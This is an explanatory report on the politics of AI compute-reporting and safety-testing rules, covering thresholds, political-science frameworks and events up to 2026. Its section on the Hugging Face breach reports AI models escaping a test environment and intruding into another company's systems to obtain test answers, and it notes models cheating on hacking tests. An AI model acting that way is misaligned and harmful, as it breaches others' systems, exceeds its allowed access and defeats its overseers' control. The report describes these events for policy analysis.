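# Why governments adopt, weaken and repeal AI compute-reporting and safety-testing rules

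## What the rules require and how researchers explain their fate

AI compute-reporting and safety-testing rules are legal duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A compute-reporting rule requires a developer to tell a public authority about a large training run or the resulting model. A safety-testing rule requires a developer to test a model for serious dangers, publish or report the results, or give outside testers or auditors access. These dangers are extreme and include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Governments began to write such rules in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared.

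The rules have fared differently. President Joe Biden imposed a reporting duty by executive order in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one safety bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one a year later. The European Union included duties for the largest models in its AI Act, and they are still law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and covers events up to June 2026. It finds that the heaviest US state proposals failed while more modest ones passed. Why some failed and others passed is mainly a political question, and political scientists have studied similar questions for decades in other fields, from university admissions to clean water.

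### Compute and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. FLOPS, also written FLOP/s, stands for floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip. Policy writers sometimes confuse FLOP with FLOPS, as CSIS does in its account of the US thresholds.

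A developer can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) processed in training. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore requires 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26, floating-point operations (FLOP). The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the top speed of each, the share of that speed actually used, and the training time in seconds. Twenty thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of it, would take about 145 days to reach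 the same total.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Biden's order used 10^26 FLOP, and the drafters of US state bills often followed it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a company can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. But it measures what goes into a model and is only a rough indicator of what the model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested when he vetoed the 2024 bill, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advised lawmakers to provide for changing both the numbers and the thing measured, for instance by counting a model's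 users.

### The duties

The lightest duty is to report a training run. The developer must tell an authority that a run above the threshold has begun or will begin, and may also have to say who owns the resulting model and how the company protects it from theft. The authority then knows that the model exists but may know little about what it can do.

Safety testing by the developer goes further than reporting. Company staff try to make the model behave dangerously, for example by checking whether it can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and then judge whether their safeguards hold. Unless the rule specifies a method, the company chooses the tests and judges the results itself.

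A safety framework is a company's written plan for such work. It lists the harms the company guards against, the test results that would concern it, the countermeasures it would then take, and the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A rule may require the company to publish the plan, usually with trade secrets blacked out. All nine texts that CSIS compared provide for a published framework, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks.

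In an outside audit, someone independent of the company may test the model or may only check that the company has followed its own framework, which is much less intrusive. New York legislators removed a requirement for third-party evaluation from the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. The Illinois bill SB 315 keeps the requirement.

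Finally, a government can test a model itself before its public release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does this testing. The right to test a model is weaker than the right to block its release, and the two are easy to confuse in debate. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a process in which companies would release certain models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order the White House issued that June provides only for voluntary access.

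Any of these duties can be binding or voluntary. A binding rule rests on a statute, a regulation or an order with legal force, and a company that breaks it may face a penalty. Voluntary duties are promises, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed in May 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have also all agreed to let CAISI examine models before release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a mixed case, because signing is optional but a company that declines must still meet the AI Act's duties in some other way. A legislature can also turn a promise into a duty by requiring a company to publish its framework and follow it. The distinction matters for the study of repeal because a voluntary arrangement can end without being repealed, when one side stops taking part.

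### Adoption, weakening and repeal

A government has adopted a rule once every actor who could stop it has let it through. A veto point is a stage at which one actor can stop a proposal. An executive order has hardly any veto points, since the president signs alone. A US state bill must normally pass two chambers and a governor. The European Commission must propose an EU regulation, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council must then agree to it. After a rule is adopted, its duties may not begin for months or years, and penalties may start later still.

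Weakening is harder to recognize. A government can narrow a rule's scope so that it covers fewer developers or models, delay its start date, or lighten the duty, for example by making a mandatory audit optional. The authority can also stop enforcing a rule whose text hasn't changed. The political scientists Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill devised two measures, density and intensity, that distinguish some of these changes. *Policy dismantling and its ripple effects on local policy-making* (Policy & Politics, 2025), which discusses local childcare programmes, explains that density refers to the scope of a policy and the people it covers, and intensity to its generosity and the structure of its requirements. By analogy, an AI rule loses density when a higher threshold exempts half the developers, and intensity when developers only have to file a notice instead of testing. One amendment can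 increase density and reduce intensity by covering more companies but requiring less of each, so describing the rule only as "weaker" or "stronger" would leave out one of the changes.

The timing of a cut also matters. A sponsor who weakens a bill to win votes is bargaining over something that is not yet policy, while the same cut after adoption removes an existing duty. Only the latter is dismantling, which *Policy dismantling at EU level* (Gravey and Jordan, 2019) defines, following earlier scholars, as "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". By that definition, Trump's revocation of Biden's order was dismantling, but Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was not, because the bill had never become law. Repeal removes a rule completely. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can have the same practical effect while the state's text remains on the books, though floor preemption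 allows stricter state laws to survive.

| Rule or bill | Place | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Canada | June 2022 (introduced) | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Interim measures for generative AI services | China | August 2023 | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | United States | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Act | European Union | June 2024 | In force |
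| SB 1047 | California | August 2024 (passed) | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | December 2024 (passed) | In force since January 2026 |
| HB 4668 | Michigan | 2025 (introduced) | Still a bill in June 2026 |
| S. 2630 | Massachusetts | 2025 (introduced) | Still a bill in June 2026 |
| SB 53 | California | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025 | Signed into law |
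| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Approved by June 2026 |
| Executive order on access to models before release | United States | June 2026 | Issued; participation voluntary |

### The multiple streams framework

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed one of the most widely used accounts of why governments act at one moment and not another. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how subjects reached the agenda of the US federal government. It describes policymakers as having little time, and many as having no settled view on most questions, while the same facts support several readings. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, distinguish this ambiguity from uncertainty because more information reduces only uncertainty. Officials who agree on every fact about a model that finds software flaws may still want different policies,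 because one sees it as a threat to hospitals, another as a tool for defending them, and a third as an advantage over China. Kingdon argued that in such conditions people more often have a favorite remedy and wait for a problem to attach it to than begin with a problem and search for the best remedy.

Later scholars built this argument into the multiple streams framework, in which three streams of activity run side by side and largely independently.

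In the problem stream, conditions compete for attention. A condition is a state of affairs, such as nobody outside a company knowing what its newest model can do. It becomes a problem when people in authority come to think they should do something about it. A worsening indicator, feedback from existing programmes or a focusing event (a sudden, visible event such as an accident) can lead them to think so. Even then, someone has to persuade policymakers to see the condition as a public problem, and researchers call this person a problem broker.

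In the policy stream, specialists in government, universities, companies and interest groups draft, criticize and combine proposals. Kingdon called the ideas in circulation a "primeval soup" and the slow process of making an idea familiar "softening up". A proposal has better chances if it is technically feasible and affordable, fits the specialists' values, and looks able to win a majority. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention can shift quickly, at least in the United States, while solutions take a long time to mature. A legislature that starts drafting only when a crisis hits will therefore usually be too late to make use of the attention.

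The politics stream contains the government, the legislature, parties, interest groups, and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning public opinion as politicians perceive it.

A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has a real chance of adoption. It can open in the problem stream when an event or indicator alarms policymakers, especially when they fear for their re-election. It can also open in the politics stream, with a change of government or a swing in the national mood. A finished proposal cannot open a window by itself. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that has invested effort in a proposal. While the window is open, the entrepreneur tries to join the streams by arguing that the proposal would solve the problem and suit the current government. Cairney and Zahariadis observe that most windows close before anyone has had the chance to use them.

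Kingdon explained how a subject reaches the agenda, but not how it then becomes law. Herweg and colleagues therefore describe a second round of joining, in which a political entrepreneur, someone in an elected leadership position such as a minister, gathers the votes through concessions, package deals and manipulation. This addition helps the framework explain why rules are weakened before adoption, since the entrepreneur may have to remove a duty from the text to win the missing votes.

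The framework needs some adjustment outside the United States. Parties matter more in parliamentary systems, and Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point out in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that it is unclear whether a common European mood exists in the EU. Autocracies such as China differ more. Herweg and colleagues argue that without a free press, problem brokers have to persuade the leader and the leader's circle. They expect officials to report a natural disaster more readily than a failed government policy, because reporting the failure may bring punishment. A proposal's fate then depends mainly on whether specialists expect the leader to approve it.

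Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied the framework to AI before any of these rules existed, studying 63 strategy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics, but the events and indicators they cited were overwhelmingly economic or geopolitical, and general statements about ethics seldom led to a specific measure. Schiff tentatively suggests that some measures looked technically unworkable and that others clashed with accepted values. On this evidence, neither the problem stream nor the policy stream was ready for a strict federal rule by 2020. We can't tell from strategy documents alone which gap mattered more, because no one was yet trying to pass such a rule.

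### Repeal as a decision of the same kind

Researchers can ask the same questions about repeal, since it is also a decision. Wenzelburger and Hartmann (2022), in *Policy formation, termination and the multiple streams framework*, asked them about Admission Post-Bac, an algorithm-based system for university admissions that France introduced in 2008 and abolished ten years later. They found that the problem and politics streams were ripe on both occasions, but that a policy entrepreneur joined a solution to the open window only when the system was introduced. "Enormous problem pressure" marked the abolition.

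A single French case cannot establish a general pattern, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A new reporting rule needs a drafted text, a threshold, an agency to receive the reports, and somebody who has thought about how they fit together, while a revocation can be one sentence long. Repeal is therefore always available unless the government also needs a replacement, so it should depend more than adoption does on who governs and how much trouble the rule appears to cause.

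Advocates of repeal still have to win attention, and they often try to do so by presenting the rule itself as the problem. Gravey and Jordan cite Judith Layzer's research on how US conservatives, after the 1980s, recast environmental protection as "red tape" that held back growth. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".

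### Four forms of dismantling

Outright repeal attracts blame, but politicians can dismantle rules in less visible ways. Bauer and Knill distinguish four forms of dismantling, based on whether politicians deliberately decide to dismantle a policy and whether they want the public to notice.

- By default, without a decision and without publicity. A government leaves a social benefit at the same cash amount while prices rise, and its value shrinks every year.
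- By moving the decision to another arena, deliberately but with less visibility. In 1994 Germany, which then chaired the Council, pushed for an independent group to review the whole body of EU law for possible cuts.
- By open action, where politicians want the credit. Australia's parliament repealed the country's carbon tax in 2014 after the new government had campaigned against it.
- By symbolic action, with publicity and little else. When Britain pressed for cuts to EU environmental law in 1992, the Commission listed for withdrawal only proposals that were not yet law, and made vague promises to update the rest.

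Real cases shift between these forms. For example, default, a change of arena and symbolic action all appear in a study of German waste policy in *Dismantling public policy*, edited by Bauer, Jordan and colleagues.

The first form, default dismantling, works differently for AI rules. A cash benefit loses value if nobody adjusts it, but an unadjusted compute threshold covers more developers as training runs grow, so neglect can broaden the rule. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Default dismantling of an AI rule is more likely to happen because an agency lacks the staff or the will to enforce it.

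The symbolic form calls for similar caution, because a change of name is weak evidence until one knows what the staff did next. Bauer and Knill count the relabeling of policies among the signs of this form. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025, but in 2026 the renamed body signed new agreements for testing before release.

Gravey and Jordan used official documents and seventeen interviews to study attempts to dismantle EU environmental policy from 1992 to 2016. To tell symbolic attempts from serious ones that failed, they looked for concrete initiatives, such as efforts to build a coalition or find a more favorable venue. Governments talked about dismantling for most of that period but achieved little. The early attempts were largely symbolic, and the later ones lacked a coalition large enough to overcome the EU's institutional obstacles. The obstacles that slow the passage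 of EU law thus also make it hard to dismantle. Research that Gravey and Jordan review found that when Congress would not repeal environmental laws, US presidents instead cut budgets and appointed officials who would apply the laws less strictly.

### The charge of hindsight

The weakness of the multiple streams framework is that researchers can fit it to any outcome afterwards. They can nearly always find an alarming event, a draft text and a determined sponsor in the months before a bill passed, and they can attribute a bill's failure to a stream that was not ready. Such explanations are circular if the outcome is the only evidence of whether the streams were ready.

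In 2016, Michael Jones and colleagues published a review of how scholars had used the framework in more than 300 articles from 2000 to 2013. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, the review found that analysts used the same terms without agreeing on what they meant. An author who defines a "window" loosely can therefore find one in hindsight wherever it suits the explanation. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, added that most applications engaged only superficially with broader policy theory, which they blamed on the framework's intuitive appeal and low "barrier to entry".

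Its defenders reply that the tools have improved. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point to agreed ways of measuring the main concepts, some quantitative tests, and a testable central hypothesis. It holds that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They accept that careless authors can still tell stories instead of testing the hypothesis, but say that these authors now have an alternative.

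The reply shows that rigorous work is possible, but not how common it is. When DeLeo and colleagues extended the 2016 review, they identified 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, with the yearly number rising from 19 to 59. They sorted these by topic, region, method and other features, but did not repeat the earlier count of how many authors examined each element of the theory. The framework could be popular and still rely on hindsight. Its central hypothesis is also hard to refute with one case, because "more likely" allows for occasional failures. To test it fairly, researchers have to include windows that closed without a law and state in advance what would count against the explanation.

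### Four expectations

If attention drives government action, governments should take up reporting and testing rules soon after an event or indicator that officials see as a danger they will have to answer for, and the rules should become easier to weaken once concern fades. Adoption when concern is low would count against this explanation, as would a grave incident that led to no serious proposal.

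On this theory, when a policy window opens, governments are likely to adopt an option that specialists, companies or another government have already worked out. CSIS found that the US state laws that passed mirror what leading developers already do. That is consistent with the theory, but equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that companies can block whatever they dislike. A well-developed duty that industry opposes would help test the two explanations, because it could pass under the first but would be blocked under the second. Mandatory audits come close to being such a duty, since companies' accounts have long been audited, though methods for testing AI models are far less settled than those for financial auditing.

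Government turnover, the replacement of those who hold executive or legislative power, should create opportunities for repeal as readily as for adoption, depending on the new government's program. If a government reversed its own course, that would show that turnover is not necessary for such changes. The second Trump administration is difficult to fit into this explanation because it came in to remove AI rules but by the spring of 2026 was considering an order on testing before release.

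A rule's legal form should affect how it ends more than it affects whether anyone attacks it. A president acting alone can revoke an executive order. Opponents of a statute have to get a repeal past most of the veto points the statute passed, so they should turn more often to delay, non-enforcement, a transfer to another authority, or preemption. An executive order that stayed in force through the term of a successor who opposed it would be evidence against this, as would a legislature that repealed its own statute outright within a year or two.

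## How AI risk becomes a problem governments act on

Specialists may know of a danger for years before any government takes responsibility for it. Kingdon's three routes to government attention (indicators, focusing events and feedback) have all drawn attention to AI, but none of them determines how governments define the problem. In Washington, the fear of dangerous models has competed with the fear of falling behind China.

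### Indicators, events and feedback

An indicator is a figure that officials follow over time, such as the unemployment rate or the number of road deaths. AI risk has no universally accepted indicator, and the nearest substitutes are model test results. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates between 8 and 14 percent, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such evidence can prompt a government to act, as Washington's reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown that spring. But legislators may find it hard to interpret, because a model that gets better at finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. A compute-reporting rule would give a government its own indicator, so revoking the rule also cuts off information that might later have caused alarm.

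Under the political scientist Thomas Birkland's stricter definition, focusing events are also fairly rare, usually harmful and limited to a particular place. Earthquakes and oil spills fit this definition, but AI harms seldom do. For example, a biased hiring program may disadvantage people in many places for months before anyone notices.

Feedback arises when officials use an existing rule and find it lacking. In June 2026, researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the Commerce Department used an export law to cut off access to the model. The Next Web reported that two members of Congress later called this an awkward use of the law and cited the episode in support of their own bill. Voluntary arrangements produce feedback too. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that companies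 decide how much their own promises cover (ARI, 2026).

Very little of this reached federal officials before ChatGPT. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs in the 63 strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and classified the events and indicators in them as "traditional" (mainly economic, military or technical) or "transformative" (scandals, disasters, protests, and signs of poverty or unfairness). Nearly 96 percent of the events and 84 percent of the indicators were traditional. Only 10 documents mentioned a transformative event, while 40 mentioned a traditional one. Yet 57 discussed ethics somewhere, almost as many as discussed innovation.

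Schiff classed expert warnings as "traditional", so the categories are only a rough guide to the dangers that frontier rules address. Even so, warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared in the documents. Schiff did all the coding alone. The documents came mostly from the executive branch, so the study cannot show what members of Congress were thinking.

### From ChatGPT to the race with China

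After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials could try the technology for themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Although no disaster had occurred, the statement drew attention, largely because company leaders rarely describe their own product as a possible cause of extinction.

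Biden's executive order followed in October 2023. In November, Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced an AI accountability bill. Congress did not pass it, and federal interest in safety rules faded. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) traces the bill's history to the present.

By 2025 a rival definition of the problem had taken over, in which powerful American models were an achievement and the danger was that regulation would slow their development while China caught up. This definition gained its own focusing event in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model close to the best American ones and US technology shares fell sharply. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

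The argument drew on familiar ideas, since 37 of Schiff's 63 documents had already discussed AI in geopolitical terms. It also lasted, as Republican leaders of the House and Senate focused mostly on innovation for the next two years, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

California and New York adopted their frontier laws in the second half of 2025, even though concern in Washington was low at the time. This counts against a simple version of the attention explanation, in which rules follow national alarm. However, state legislators may have had reasons for concern that federal leaders did not share.

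### The Hugging Face breach

On July 11, 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking other systems. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, which they had inferred it probably held.

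Hugging Face shut the intruders out two days later and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The company called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later brought in the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

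The known damage was limited. The models reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets on its site. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on other services. The incident was alarming because nobody had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI said they were so focused on solving the test problems that they went to extreme lengths to find the answers.

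People drew different lessons from the breach. Some lawmakers cited it as evidence that AI can escape human control. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues that people were responsible, because they had trained the models to find weaknesses, given them hacking problems to solve and removed safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took it as an argument for open collaboration and for giving every defender access to AI. The lawmakers' reading favors a legal power to shut models down, and the paper's favors stricter duties on developers. Delangue's gives little support to either policy.

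### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity in the company when he left.

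Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

Coxon's announcement stood out because an insider had given up money to speak and colleagues still at the company publicly agreed. It did not rest on a new accident or test result. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom debate AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent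 action. Republican leaders and some Democrats showed no such urgency, and one senior Democrat on a committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

Coxon's effect is hard to separate from that of other events that week. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just called for a coordinated slowdown. On September 9 OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to develop AI more slowly. The July breach had probably also made Coxon's warning easier to believe. He thought such incidents gave some hope of regulation, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

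Trump responded with the rival definition of the problem. He called the fear of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and promised not to hinder an industry that might grow to a quarter of the US economy. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown* also reports him saying that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad conduct. If so, even someone who accepted that AI was dangerous would not need a new rule.

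### Responses and coincidences

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran used the Hugging Face breach to promote a bill they already had, as Kingdon would expect of policy entrepreneurs. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, and The Next Web wrote that the timing was "not a coincidence". But *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), in Virtualization & Cloud Review, points out that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The bill's reporting duty also exempts incidents that occur during structured testing, as this one did.

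The Frontier Act, another bill introduced the same day, would require audits of large developers, create a new under secretary of commerce, and set up a system for licensing auditors. Its sponsors are unlikely to have worked all that out in two days, so here too the breach probably publicized existing work.

*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a press release from Josh Gottheimer's office, names the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the Stop Rogue AI Act. The release is dated September 9, but Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported the bill six days earlier, which rules out Coxon's resignation as the bill's cause. The bill would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents on an organization's networks. Although it is the clearest legislative response to the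 breach, it would not require frontier developers to report training runs or test their models.

The evidence is weaker for two other decisions. Newsom signed a California law on independent AI auditors on September 9, the day after Coxon resigned. The legislature had already passed it, so the resignation could at most have influenced the signature, and only the dates connect the two. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. That wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that the negotiators had the summer's incidents in mind.

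The Senate talks show how far attention can advance a proposal. Thune, Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz were reworking the 2023 bill before Coxon spoke. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they were considering giving the commerce secretary the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and to send government auditors to test products.

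Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29. The senators had a recognized problem and a draft, but the House was not due back until after the midterm elections and Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules. In the multiple streams framework, the politics stream was not ready. Democrats then won control of Congress and take over in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight for them, partly because Trump still resists anything that might hinder the industry.

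### Stories, expertise and simulated politicians

These episodes show what lawmakers did after a warning, but not what they would have done without it. An experiment can make that comparison, at least for small acts. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned legislators to messages built around a story or expert information, or to a plainer message for comparison. They also varied whether the message presented AI as an ethical question or as a matter of economic and international competition. They measured engagement by actions such as clicking on a link.

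In the experiment, stories engaged legislators as effectively as expert information, and both did better than the plainer message. This may be surprising in such a technical field, and it fits the reaction to Coxon, whose warning was a personal story with little new evidence. But a legislator risks nothing by clicking on a link, and the experiment cannot show whether a story wins votes for a bill that companies oppose.

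Researchers cannot stage an AI disaster to see how politicians respond, so some simulate the response. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) assembles 1,233 laws, bills and other policy instruments. Its system uses language models to predict whether a measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. In some versions, each model plays one actor and exchanges messages with the others. Its persona is built from dated public records such as votes, lobbying disclosures and company filings. Researchers could use such a system to ask whether a vetoed bill would have passed after a hypothetical attack.

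The answer would be weak evidence about real legislatures. The attack never happened, so there would be no outcome to check it against. Language models are also trained on many accounts of disasters leading to laws, and may reproduce the theory that the simulation is supposed to test. Their training data may include the later history of the bill as well. Le and colleagues withhold later events from the material they give the models, but acknowledge that this cannot remove what a model learned in training. They also cite research showing that role-playing models agree with one another too readily, misrepresent the groups they stand for, and carry political biases. In one review they cite, 15 of 35 studies with simulated people relied on plausibility alone to validate their results.

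The events of 2026 are better evidence than a simulation, and less encouraging for supporters of new rules. By early December, Congress had still not passed a binding safety-testing rule, despite a real intrusion and a widely reported warning. A more destructive attack might have a greater effect, but a simulation is not a reliable way to estimate how much greater.

### Acting before harm appears

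Most of the dangers that frontier rules address have not yet occurred, and people disagree about whether governments should legislate before they do. One argument for waiting is that early rules may lack political support. Companies have to comply with a rule immediately, but nobody can prove that it prevented a catastrophe. Frightening forecasts can also backfire. The senior Democrat who disagreed with Coxon said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Lawmakers who act early may also regulate the wrong thing, then have to defend the rule after the alarm has passed. Biden's order is an uncertain example of this. He issued it when concern was high, and it was revoked when Trump took office, but Trump's election explains the revocation at least as well as any loss of public concern.

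The opposing argument is that proof may come too late to be useful. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments can change a technology's course while it is new but cannot yet foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms are clear, society depends on the technology and changing it is difficult. If the danger is extreme, the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that calls for more evidence helped the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delay regulation. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence about AI risks.

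Waiting to regulate is less dangerous if small, visible accidents come before large ones, because each accident informs lawmakers and builds support for a rule. The Hugging Face breach was such an accident, in which the models misbehaved seriously but did limited damage. But the public learned of it because the models broke into another company, which detected them and disclosed the breach. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have known.

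Unlike a ban on advanced AI, reporting and testing rules can therefore be defended even if the feared danger turns out to be small, because they would give the government evidence that it was small. The Senate talks also give a practical reason to draft rules early. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced their bill almost three years before Coxon resigned, but negotiators were still arguing over what it should require when Congress was finally paying attention.

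## Which policy options are available and which survive

By September 2026, several state legislatures had agreed on frontier AI laws, but the Senate had not. The state legislatures drew on two options that had circulated since 2023, the compute threshold and the published safety framework. Specialists proposed the threshold, and companies largely devised the framework. Most frontier AI laws now combine the two, but legislators have dropped many of the stricter duties that drafters tried to add.

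### From research papers to law

The compute threshold moved from research papers into law within months, whereas Kingdon expected specialists to spend years making an idea familiar. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) described the literature as scarce and cited only four papers that had suggested such thresholds, two of them from 2023. Biden's executive order included a threshold by the end of October 2023. CSIS reports that this threshold then became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules for large models at about the same time.

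The idea spread quickly in part because the community of specialists was small. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after Newsom vetoed it, began chairing a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned.

The threshold also met Kingdon's tests of feasibility and cost. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can check a developer's training compute without seeing the model's design or data. A threshold also spares small companies, because computing power is expensive. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, they estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Legislators could therefore cover a few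 rich companies and assure startups that the law would not apply to them.

Hooker (2024) objected in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government had justified choosing a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 over any other figure. When Hooker wrote, no model in use met the US threshold. That probably made the threshold easier to adopt, since no company yet had to change its behavior.

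### A model between the two thresholds

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, shows how much the choice of number matters. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The compute used to train Meta's model was almost four times the EU threshold but 38 percent of the US one. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, while the US state laws do not cover it. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold of 10^26 operations.

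Later US drafters mostly kept 10^26 and disagreed about which financial tests to add.

| Law or bill | Training compute (operations) | Cost or spending test | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, US (revoked) | Over 10^26 | None | None |
| AI Act, EU | Over 10^25; the Commission can also designate smaller models | None | None |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million per model; lower for fine-tuned versions | None |
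| SB 53, California | Over 10^26 | None | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million per model; over $5 million for distilled models | None |
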